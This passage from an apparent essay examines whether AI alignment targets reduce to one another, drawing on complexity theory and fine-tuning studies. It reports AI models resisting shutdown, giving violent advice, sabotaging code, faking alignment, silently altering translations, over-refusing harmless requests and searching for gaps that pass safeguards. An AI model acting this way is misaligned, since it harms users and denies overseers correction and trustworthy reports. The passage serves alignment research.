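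The plan also has to deal with manipulation that people wouldn't recognise. In one of ARC's examples, someone watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer, and five years later decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong at any point, so factual questions about the next day would not expose the manipulation. ARC suggested comparing many futures in which the person sees different advertisements. If they come to love paperclips in only one future out of 1,000, the AI should distrust that conclusion. But this requires the AI to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, which may be a separate unsolved problem. The test could also mislead, because if most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, comparing them would make sanity look like the anomaly.

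ARC's argument is therefore an outline of a reduction from outer alignment to ELK, with an unknown amount of extra work. It doesn't extend to the whole of V, because the last step trains a new AI on the chosen goal, and that AI might behave well in training but seek power afterwards. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this, but expected the techniques that solved ELK to help with it too. They called ELK "much narrower than 'alignment'" but also suspected that it might contain most of the real difficulty. If it does, solving ELK is a large part of the work of solving V, but that alone doesn't make ELK alignment-complete.

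### A truth-telling AI that people can't correct

Soares, a pessimist, gives the clearest counterexample to the hardness half. In his 2022 review of other people's research plans, he replied to an imagined version of Cotton-Barratt's case for truthful AI, which he admitted might be inaccurate. He agreed that an AI that reliably told the truth would be an enormous advance, because its builders would have learned how to keep a highly capable AI directed at something they chose. But he said they would "still have to make it corrigible" or risk human extinction.

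Truth-telling might not be enough. An AI that cares only about giving true answers has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't give any answers afterward. If they ask whether it intends to resist, it will say yes, but by then they may have no way to act on the answer. Such an AI meets S but not V, so honesty is not alignment-complete if the honest AI must itself satisfy V.

The counterexample is weaker if a reduction may reuse the builders' methods. Soares compared truth with a simpler target, turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a particular arrangement of carbon atoms, whereas telling the truth depends on what people understand and on translating an AI's unfamiliar concepts into human words. A team that could direct an AI at truth might therefore find it fairly easy to direct another at corrigibility. Soares didn't draw this conclusion,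 and it holds only if describing corrigibility adds little work. He did say some targets, including deference to operators, are easier to aim for because they are simpler to conceptualise.

He also doubted that ELK would keep working if an AI's abilities increased rapidly. The AI might develop concepts that its reporter couldn't translate. If the reporter became more capable at the same rate, people would need a way to keep it honest too. This is another argument that S is hard, but Soares's point about corrigibility would hold even if someone solved S.

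### Would a fully aligned AI always be honest?

An AI gains from deceiving people mainly when its goals differ from theirs, so full value alignment would remove the usual motive for deception. This supports membership, the claim that solving alignment would also solve honesty. It doesn't show that honesty is as hard as full value alignment, because a reporter with no stake in the outcome might be honest without sharing anyone's values.

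Even membership has exceptions, because a fully aligned AI might tell benevolent lies. Suppose it answers an emergency call from a climber lost at night, who asks whether she is close to shelter. She is far from it. If the AI tells her the truth, she will probably give up and freeze, but if it says she is nearly there, she will probably keep walking and live. An AI that pursues what people value will give weight to both honesty and her life, so it might lie to her.

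Its other callers give it a reason not to lie. Suppose 1,000 lost climbers call each year and 900 of them really are close. Lying to the other 100 would save 20 lives. But if people learned that the AI tells everyone they are close, they would stop believing it. If 5 per cent of the 900 then gave up, 45 people would die, more than the 20 the lies would have saved. Evans and colleagues make the general point that people who can't tell an AI's true statements from its false ones have to distrust both. An aligned AI that talks to millions of people would therefore lie less readily than a kind friend might. It could still lie if the stakes were high and it was confident that nobody would find out, unless human values forbid even that.

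An aligned AI would depart from the other two targets more often. It might help plan a surprise party, which requires creating a false belief for a few days. It would also refuse to tell an employer about a patient's illness, or to tell a would-be poisoner which chemicals to mix, no matter how relevant the information was to their questions.

Membership is more plausible if people can reuse the method that produced the aligned AI. Evans and colleagues argue that a fully general alignment method could align an AI with anyone, including someone who values truthfulness above all. The table's verdicts allow this reuse and assume that each AI is capable enough to foresee a plan's effects.

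| Target | Does it yield V? | Would a fully aligned AI always meet it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | No, since it can refuse to answer | No, because of rare benevolent lies | Easier |
| Non-deceptive | No, since it can openly withhold what matters | No, because of kind or playful deceptions as well | Probably easier |
| Forthcoming | Only if people can also get good plans, judge them and carry them out safely | No, because it would keep many things private | Complete, if that takes little extra work |

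### A strict rule against lying

Designers could instead require an AI never to lie, whatever the stakes. If human values permit some benevolent lies, no single AI could then satisfy both V and S. The fully aligned AI would lie to the climber. The strictly sincere one would either let her freeze or refuse to answer, and she might take a refusal as bad news. People who had solved V could still achieve S, but only by building a second AI.

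The strict rule makes an AI more useful for checking plans. Suppose the water adviser thinks that the managers care too much about the coastal wells and that a dry summer would be far worse. If it allows itself benevolent lies, it may tell them that the wells are safe. If its values and forecasts are good, the lie will benefit the region. But the managers are asking because they don't know whether its values are good, and an adviser with bad values could give them the same reassurance. They need an adviser that tells the truth even when it is confident that a lie would be better for everyone.

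A strict rule is also simpler to state. An AI that lies only when lying is kind must judge which lies people would endorse on reflection, which takes much of the understanding of human values that V requires. An AI that never asserts anything it believes is false doesn't need to make that judgement, so strict sincerity is a more promising first step, but also one a team could achieve while learning very little about how to solve V.

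## Worst-case hardness and what is good enough in practice

Many of the reductions discussed so far need an AI that meets its target in every situation, such as one that never lies, whatever the stakes. Engineers usually settle for less. NP-completeness also concerns algorithms that give the exact answer on every instance, even the hardest. A problem can be NP-complete whether or not its typical instances are easy, and whether or not nearly perfect answers are easy to find.

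### Nearly perfect answers

An everyday version of the knapsack problem is to load a van with the most valuable goods it can carry. With 100 items there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible loads, far too many for any computer to try. But if every item weighs a whole number of kilograms and the van carries at most 1,000 kilograms, a program can find the best load by filling in a table with a row for each item and a column for each capacity up to 1,000. Each cell holds the greatest value that a van of that capacity could carry using only the items down to that row. To fill a cell, the program compares leaving that row's item out with putting it in, working out both values from the row above. The table has about 100,000 cells, so an ordinary computer finishes it in well under a second.

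This doesn't prove that knapsack is in P. The size of the table grows with the capacity itself, while polynomial time is measured against the number of digits needed to write the capacity down. A capacity of 10³⁰ takes only 31 digits to write, but the table would need 10³² cells.

When the numbers are large, a program can still get as close to the best load as anyone likes by rounding. Suppose the most valuable item is worth £1,000,000 and every item would fit in the van on its own. Rounding each value down to a multiple of £100 lowers the total for a load of up to 100 items by at most £10,000. The best load is worth at least £1,000,000, so the error is at most 1 per cent. The program can then use a table that has a column for each multiple of £100 up to £100 million and records the lightest load worth that much. This takes about 100 million cells, however large the weights are. Reducing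 the error to 0.1 per cent takes ten times as many.

Satisfiability is hard even to approximate well. MAX-3SAT asks for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses of a 3-SAT formula as possible. If each clause has three different variables, only one of the eight settings of those variables makes it false, so tossing a coin for each variable satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any larger fixed fraction of the maximum number of satisfiable clauses. This holds even for formulas in which every clause can be satisfied at once.

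The exact forms of knapsack and 3-SAT reduce to each other, so an ordinary reduction need not preserve how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the answer. Independent set, the problem of inviting as many friends as possible without inviting any two who quarrel, shows how this can happen. An equivalent problem is to leave out as few friends as possible so that no quarrelling pair remains. A quick method is to find a quarrelling pair, leave out both, and repeat until no such pair remains. This never leaves out more than twice the minimum. Suppose 1,000 friends split into 500 quarrelling pairs. The best plan leaves out 500 and invites 500. The quick method leaves out all 1,000, which is within its guarantee for the second problem but invites nobody.

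The same could happen between alignment targets. Even if full value alignment (V) reduces to corrigibility (S), an AI that resists one correction in 1,000 might not provide a useful solution to V if the reduction depends on that correction. A good enough solution to S could therefore be achievable even if one to V is not.

Complexity theorists have stricter kinds of reduction that also convert approximate answers to one problem into approximate answers to another. Supporters of alignment-completeness would need something similar to show that the practical versions of two targets are equally hard, and so far they haven't offered it. Alignment could still resemble MAX-3SAT, where even getting close to the best answer is hard.

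### Typical instances

Average-case complexity studies how hard a problem is when its instances come from a particular probability distribution. Von Ahn's definition of a hard AI problem also uses such a distribution. The distribution can affect difficulty more than the problem itself does. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet companies routinely check chip designs and software with programs called SAT solvers, which handle formulas with millions of clauses. A typical solver guesses the value of a variable and follows the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses that caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. Formulas that describe real chips have a lot of structure, so one new clause often rules out an enormous number of assignments.

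The same solvers can fail on much smaller formulas. One family of formulas encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing. This claim is plainly false, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that any refutation by resolution, the form of reasoning behind most SAT solvers, grows exponentially with n. For 50 holes, the formula has only 2,550 variables.

Nobody knows how easy it is, in general, to run into hard instances. In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, depending on which unproved assumptions are true. In one, Heuristica, NP-complete problems have hard instances, but finding one takes about as long as solving it, so people hardly ever come across one. In another, Cryptomania, people can easily produce problems that they can solve but an eavesdropper can't, so strangers can send each other secret messages.

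### Completeness theorems about checking safety

Researchers have proved some completeness theorems about AI safety. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that verifying an AI's safety is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check quickly. Here, the certificate is an input on which the AI acts unsafely. To prove hardness, Yao takes a formula with m variables and defines an AI that reads m bits as an assignment and acts safely exactly when that assignment makes the formula true. The AI is therefore safe on every input if and only if the formula is a tautology, and deciding whether a formula is a tautology is known to be coNP-complete.

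The theorem depends on Yao's assumption that verification must rule out harm on every possible input. Yao claims that the result still holds when people tolerate some errors, but the proof covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the input length in bits. There are 2ᵐ possible inputs, so a rate below 2⁻ᵐ means no bad inputs at all. Yao also claims that verifying a system to a realistic tolerance, such as one in a billion, is intractable if the system is sufficiently complex. The proof doesn't support this, because one in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only when m is at most 29, and testers could then try every input, about 537 million at most.

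With more bits, testers can sample. If an AI handles three billion random inputs without a failure, they can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below one in a billion. The number of samples needed doesn't grow with m. The main weaknesses of sampling are that the AI may later receive inputs unlike those in the test and that, as Nayebi warns, the sample may miss rare states where mistakes are very harmful.

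Some of Yao's other theorems are less convincing. In one, Yao claims that the set of safe neural networks has measure zero, so a network with random parameters would have no chance of being safe. The proof assumes that a network's margin of safety changes continuously with its parameters. But if it does, a network with more than the required margin stays safe under any small enough change, so the proof fails. In another theorem, Yao hides harmful behaviour behind a secret cryptographic key. The AI in that proof misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose it 99.9 per cent of the time.

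Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves completeness theorems for programs with no limit on their running time. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each one may run. Pérez-Acle considers three requirements separately:

- *Safety*: the program never performs a forbidden action.
- *Confidentiality*: the program publishes the same things whichever of two values a secret has.
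- *Response*: the program eventually answers every request.

The *arithmetic hierarchy* classifies such requirements by how many times their definitions switch between "for every" and "there is". Safety means that for every time t, the program has done nothing forbidden by t. This definition uses only "for every", so safety is at the level called Π⁰₁. Response means that for every request, there is a time by which the program has answered. The added "there is" puts response one level higher, at Π⁰₂. Confidentiality is also at Π⁰₂, because everything published in one run must eventually appear in the same place in the other. Pérez-Acle proves that each requirement is complete for its level.

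Response and confidentiality therefore reduce to each other, and Pérez-Acle gives one of the reductions explicitly, building a new program around any program p. If the secret is 0, the new program publishes zeros forever. If the secret is 1, it runs p on request 0, then request 1, and so on, publishing a zero after each answer. If p answers every request, the new program publishes endless zeros whichever secret it holds. If request 7 is the first that p never answers, the run with secret 1 stops after seven zeros. So anyone who could decide whether the new program keeps its secret could decide whether p answers every request.

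Safety reduces to response, but neither response nor confidentiality reduces to safety. Pérez-Acle shows that an imaginary machine able to settle every ordinary halting question could decide whether any program is safe, but could not always decide the other two requirements. Safety is therefore strictly easier to check than response, which is a small formal counterexample to the idea that all safety properties are equally hard. Proving that a program never does anything forbidden would be a real achievement, but a gatekeeper who could always do that still couldn't tell which programs always answer.

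Even the easiest of these requirements has no complete test. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut forever only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have failed to prove for almost three centuries. Watching the program would reveal a violation if one happened, but however long the program ran, watching it could not rule out a later one.

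### Checking any program and building one

These theorems apply to an inspector who must judge any program, not to a builder, who can choose one that is easy to check. For instance, an inspector can easily see that a program that loads a fixed number and returns it meets all three of Pérez-Acle's requirements, although that program is useless.

Useful programs can also be easy to check if the checker is allowed to reject some safe ones. Linux computers often let users add small programs to the core of the operating system. A verifier accepts only the programs it can prove safe, and programmers learn to write code that passes. Pérez-Acle also recommends writing requirements so that a finite record is enough to show whether they were met. For example, "publishes a signed statement before acting" is much easier to confirm than "never does anything forbidden".

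*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no verifier for highly expressive AIs can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. The Linux verifier is incomplete because it rejects some safe programs, so programmers have to do some rewriting, but they still get useful programs. People might be able to make the same tradeoff in alignment if they built AIs from parts they could check.

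Teams that train neural networks have less freedom than programmers because they don't write the network's rules line by line. They are partly in the position of an inspector who has to make sense of someone else's program. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects several results about this problem, including a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of a common kind of network is NP-complete. The paper accepts that such results don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but argues that they limit the prospects for a general procedure that could certify alignment in open-ended use. Whether the networks people actually train are closer in difficulty to chip designs or to pigeonhole problems is an empirical question.

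### When the AI searches for gaps

Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that AI alignment differs from ordinary software engineering. Quicksort, a common method of sorting lists, is slow on some lists but good enough in practice because it is fast on nearly all of them. But a capable AI with slightly wrong goals searches for whatever scores best on its objective instead of meeting situations at random, and the best score may come from a gap in the specification. Yao concludes that such an AI turns every deployment into a worst case.

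In Pérez-Acle's simulations, only 1.6 per cent of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, a test that ran each program for 8 steps passed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones. A test of 32 steps passed 0.2 per cent, and tests of 128 steps or more passed none. Pérez-Acle then wrote a program to defeat each checker. It gets the checker's verdict on the program itself and does the opposite. At all eight time limits tested, every checker that gave its verdict without running the program for the full limit was wrong about the program written to defeat it. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical".

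Yao is right that a low average failure rate can be misleading when an AI searches hard for gaps. But the argument conflates the worst input for a particular AI with the worst AI for a verifier to check, which is what the coNP theorem concerns. Searching for gaps makes the worst input matter, but an AI that must be safe on its worst input can still be easy to verify. Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam, and a steel stop prevents any gate from opening more than halfway. However cleverly the AI searches, it can't open a gate further, and an engineer can confirm this by looking at the stop.

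Some worst inputs may also be too hard to find. A failure that occurs on one input in 10³⁰, with no pattern that leads to it, makes no practical difference if neither the AI nor anyone else can search that many inputs. Cryptographers similarly design codes to resist attackers with limited computing power, because most practical codes would fail against an attacker with unlimited power. The corresponding standard in alignment would be that an AI has no harmful failures it could find with its resources. This is weaker than Yao's standard but still demanding, since a very capable AI might find failures that its testers could not.

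Finally, an AI might not search for gaps at all. An AI that cares about what people meant, even imperfectly, has a reason to avoid exploiting the gaps it notices and to report them. The case for worst-case standards is strongest if training tends to give an AI goals that exploiting gaps would serve, so it depends partly on how well alignment is already going.

### Adversaria and Basinland

In a talk in October 2025, Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, borrowed Impagliazzo's approach. He described two extreme worlds and said we don't know which one we are in. Edmund Lau and others wrote up the talk as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*.

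In *Adversaria*, alignment is a security problem. Capable AIs find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they intended, and a single weakness can be fatal. Partial solutions are dangerous because they make people feel safer than they are. People in this world would need more time, a much deeper understanding of intelligence, and tighter restrictions on deploying AIs.

In *Basinland*, alignment is hard but not adversarial. Training has many basins of attraction, and if an AI starts near a good one, automated methods and other AIs can pull it the rest of the way. This is broader than Christiano's claim about corrigibility, because the starting point could be any roughly good pattern of behaviour. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* suggests that any sufficiently capable agent would converge on full alignment if its goals started close enough. Irving is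 more cautious, saying that Basinland is not safe and that people would still need to monitor their AIs and respond to incidents.

Imperfect safeguards are much more useful in Basinland than in Adversaria. Suppose a company uses five safeguards, each of which stops 90 per cent of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, only one harmful action in 100,000 gets past all five, which might be good enough in Basinland. In Adversaria, the AI looks for actions that will pass all five. Multiplying the failure rates is then a poor guide to the risk, which depends on whether the AI can find such an action.

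Partial solutions aren't enough in Adversaria, but this doesn't make alignment-completeness true there, because partially solving a target is different from fully solving a smaller one. A reliable shutdown mechanism, for example, might have fewer gaps to defend than a complete account of human values. In Basinland, a smaller target has another advantage, which is that a rough version of it could improve.

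Irving suggested several questions whose answers might distinguish the two worlds. Which kinds of training produce robust alignment, and which produce fragile alignment? How does the pressure to optimise in deployment interact with gaps in the specification? Can people find methods of oversight that work beyond human-level intelligence? He thought these questions might not yet be precise enough to settle the matter. The table gives experiments that would make them more specific.

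| Experiment | Result expected in Basinland | Result expected in Adversaria |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly damage a well-behaved AI's goals, then continue its normal training | The damage shrinks | The damage remains, or the AI learns to hide it |
| Repair every known failure, then search ten times as hard | New failures become rare and mild | Serious new failures keep appearing |
| Let an AI consider many more plans under the same imperfect goal | Its choices stay acceptable | More of its choices exploit the gaps |
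| Add another independent-looking safeguard | Fewer harmful actions get through | The AI finds actions that pass the new safeguard too |

How results change as AIs become more capable would be more informative than any single result. If a test found failures in every model one year and fewer failures the next, even with a stronger search, that would be evidence for Basinland, whereas stronger models needing ever more repairs would be evidence for Adversaria. Irving thinks the way people train and deploy AIs may determine which world they are in, so the evidence might apply to only one way of training AIs.

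Encouraging results would be the hardest to interpret, because an AI that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. Experimenters can partly guard against being misled by secretly training a fault into an AI and asking a separate team to find it. If the team misses it, its failure to find faults in other AIs is weak evidence for Basinland.

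## Do alignment properties move together in trained models?

If training a model to have one alignment property reliably gave it the others, that would be some reason to expect that solving one part of alignment would solve the rest. Researchers can look for this by fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a small set of examples) and then measuring behaviour the examples didn't cover.

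### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money and claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the insecure code was framed as educational. This suggests that the model learned from the apparent intent behind the code as well as the code.

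The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original rate was about 20 per cent on eight questions the experimenters picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models, training each one twice. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times.

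They also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before their other behaviour got worse. In five of the seven training runs that produced emergent misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the new coding habit. A model can therefore learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned, at least for a while.

### Characters learned from text

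Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They got similar results by training GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money fast, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice made suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into features that people can try to interpret. They searched 2.1 million features for those that had become more active after the bad training and that changed behaviour when turned up or down. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed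 misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its initial training text. A character who gives malicious advice about brakes probably also approves of robbing banks, so training that strengthens the first habit strengthens the whole character. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Amplifying a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They searched a million web documents for material that matched these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

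*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead attributes the effect to narrow training wearing away a model's earlier safety training. This fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that better-aligned models deteriorated more. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned as the normal one.

Wang and colleagues needed only 35 training steps, of four examples each, to reverse the misalignment of the model that had learned to write insecure code. Training on secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, lowered it to 0.5 per cent. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so its general behaviour had recovered better than its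 coding.

### Cheating on coding tasks

Learning to reward hack can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by trial and error on tasks from Anthropic's actual training. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage code and pretend to be aligned, though nobody had rewarded it for any of this.

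Two of their results are evidence against a fixed link between these behaviours. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks that used tools. When the experimenters told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the other misbehaviour mostly did not appear. Whether learning to cheat leads to other misbehaviour seems to depend on what the cheating implies about the character the model is playing.

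Wang and colleagues saw a more limited spread in their own experiment with cheating. Their models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but scored 0 per cent on the main test of misalignment, so that test alone would not have detected the spread.

### Does good behaviour spread as well?

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, ran the reverse experiment. They took a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, that was helpful but had no safety training, and fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to harmful requests. In the narrow versions, the harmful requests were either all about harassment or all about illegal acts. The models still became safer across a broad benchmark, including in categories the researchers had filtered out of the training data.

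They wrote the safe answers under four sets of principles, three based on consequentialism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics, and one on the AI's subordination to human authority. All four made the models safer, but each model also tended to endorse the ethical beliefs behind its training. The one trained on consequentialist answers, for instance, agreed more with consequentialist statements than with Kantian ones. Models with quite different values can therefore learn to refuse harmful requests, so a good safety score is weak evidence of which values a model has, and full value alignment would depend on those values.

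The subordinate model is the closest of the four to a corrigible AI, and its safety did improve. But its training examples were refusals of harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show that deference alone would have improved safety. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes several ways to train a model for corrigibility and nothing else, which would allow a cleaner test. *Corrigibility Transformation* reports corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in suitably prompted language models, but its method is meant to work with nearly any goal, good or bad.

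The best evidence on honesty concerns whether one kind of honesty transfers to another. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that models trained to admit their own mistakes also became more honest in very different settings, including when asked about a hidden objective. Such honesty would help an investigator, but a model that admits to a harmful objective may still pursue it. The paper calls the effect of training data on the spread of honesty "mostly an open question".

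Dishonesty may spread more easily than broad misalignment. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarises work by Hu and colleagues, who found that making 1 per cent of training samples misaligned could reduce honest behaviour by over 20 per cent. Wang and colleagues needed much more bad data to produce broad misalignment. In their study, 25 per cent was enough when the data was health advice, and 75 per cent when it was code. The two studies measured different things, so honesty might start to fail well before a model looks malicious.

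Good early training also doesn't protect a model from becoming misaligned later. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pretrained on data that presented AI in different ways. Some behaved much better at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports.

### Similar totals, different faults

A single score can make properties seem to move together when they don't. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, for a total of 104 combinations. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, using 3,202 test items and leaving out any on the same subject as the training data.

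For each behaviour, they calculated how much of the remaining room for misbehaviour the model had used up:

(rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

A model that deceived in 60 per cent of cases before training and 77 per cent afterwards would score 0.17 ÷ 0.40, or 0.425. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The table shows the scores of four of the models, averaged over the datasets.

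| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 |

In Ministral, nearly every alignment property got worse. In the two Gemma models, deception rose a good deal while sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) hardly changed. The deception figures are partly a result of the formula, which measures a rise against the room left for it. The models already deceived in 46 to 70 per cent of cases before the training, so even a small rise produces a high score. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score.

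Domingues and colleagues compared these profiles with scores on the eight questions that Betley's group had made standard. Scores on those questions correlated strongly with the average amount of change (0.84). But among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. So different kinds of misbehaviour seem to generally rise or fall together, but this tendency leaves a lot of variation unexplained.

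Even a misaligned model can keep some honesty about itself. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models' average score when assessing their own misalignment rose from 0.043 before harmful training to 0.525 after it, then fell to 0.187 after realignment. The models' self-assessments changed with their behaviour, so the harmful training had not destroyed every kind of honesty at once.

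### Training that helps with one fault and worsens another

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested consistency training, a common method that teaches a model to give consistent answers across different samples or wordings. At the UK AI Security Institute, they built 108 models with deliberate faults and applied seven versions of the method. The training generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, and the best versions reduced reward hacking in 80 per cent of runs. But every version increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs.

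The proposed explanation is that making a model consistent tends to remove faults that appear only some of the time and strengthen faults that are already stable. A model that cheats in only some of its attempts may settle on honest work, while one that always agrees with the user will agree even more firmly. The experiment shows that a developer can't judge a training method by its effect on one fault. It doesn't show that fixing reward hacking causes sycophancy, because each model had one main fault.

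Harmlessness and honesty can conflict more directly. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that alignment training can cause models to silently override their assigned task. Suppose a court asks a model to translate a threatening letter, and the model softens the threats without saying so. The translation is less offensive, but it misleads the court. An open refusal would have been both harmless and honest, so the conflict arises only if training rewards milder content without also rewarding disclosure of the change.

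### Ten failures and how far the fixes carried

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a much larger attempt to repair models, using Claude Opus 4.8 agents as researchers. For each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and power seeking, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and built on whatever worked.

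For each failure, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, but that test always concerned the same failure. In these main runs, Chen and colleagues did not measure whether, for example, a fix for deception also reduced power seeking, so the runs can't show whether fixing one failure fixes the others. The unseen tests also stayed close to the original problem. Chen and colleagues treated lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms of deception, and noted that a fix for one might not work for the other.

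Some fixes didn't even carry over to other tests of the same failure. In prompt injection, a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. When a team of agents worked on a single test of this failure, their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. The same method closed only 2 per cent of the gap on a second test and made the model worse on a third. The methods became more general only when the agents had to improve scores on several tests at once.

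Chen and colleagues also ran two week-long searches on larger models, in which the agents had to reduce a slightly different list of ten failures together. In the run on a 32-billion-parameter model, 116 of 340 attempts improved all ten. Willingness to give harmful help got worse in 135 attempts, though usually slightly. The ten goals are therefore largely compatible, but because the agents were aiming at all ten, their success doesn't show that achieving one goal also achieves the others.

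The main drawback was reduced helpfulness. The table compares the best model that passed every check with the highest-scoring model, which Chen and colleagues rejected because it refused too many harmless requests. Each figure is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the model closed.

| Failure | Best accepted model | Highest-scoring rejected model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 9.4% | 43.2% |
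| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Deception | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 42.5% | 73.7% |

A model that refuses more requests can score better on many safety measures at once. Unless experimenters measure refusals separately, they could easily mistake these better scores for a sign that improving one alignment property had improved the others.

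The study offers some support for a different kind of transfer. In the main runs, the agents looked for a separate fix for each failure, and the same research procedure produced one every time. This resembles the form of reduction in which builders may reuse their methods. However, the procedure needed good tests of each failure before it could start, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to problems that people can't easily measure.

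### What movement in today's models can show

Most of the evidence that alignment properties move together comes from experiments that damaged them. Several properties can fail together because they depend on the same thing, yet improving one may not improve the others. If training on insecure code makes a model less honest, it doesn't follow that training on secure code will make a model honest. Experiments in which a little good data restored a damaged model are more relevant, but those models had behaved well shortly before and may have needed only a little training to return to a character they had already learned.

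A correlation also doesn't establish a reduction, which would have to turn *any* solution to one problem into a solution to the other with little extra work. The experiments cover a few training methods on models that all learned from similar human writing. In that writing, people who cheat often lie as well, which may be enough to link cheating and lying in a model. Anthropic's result with permitted cheating shows that developers can weaken such a link by changing the instructions.

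The cases where one property changes without another are limited evidence too. In Gemma-3-4B, deception got worse while sycophancy stayed the same, so the two are not a single property. But no one in these studies had solved either problem to the standard a completeness claim would need, such as one false answer in 100,000. A team that reached that standard for honesty might have learned enough to make corrigibility easy, and experiments on partial fixes can't rule this out.

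Transfer may also change as models become more capable. The tests work only if people or other models can recognise a bad answer. If a more capable model learned to deceive only where nobody could check, it could pass today's tests for honesty and harmlessness, and its scores on the two would still rise and fall together. Long training by trial and error might also weaken the characters a model learned from text, and so weaken whatever links its good habits.

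### Two readings of current models

Some researchers think alignment is turning out to be fairly easy. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he had left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that models now learn to understand human values from human text, and that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

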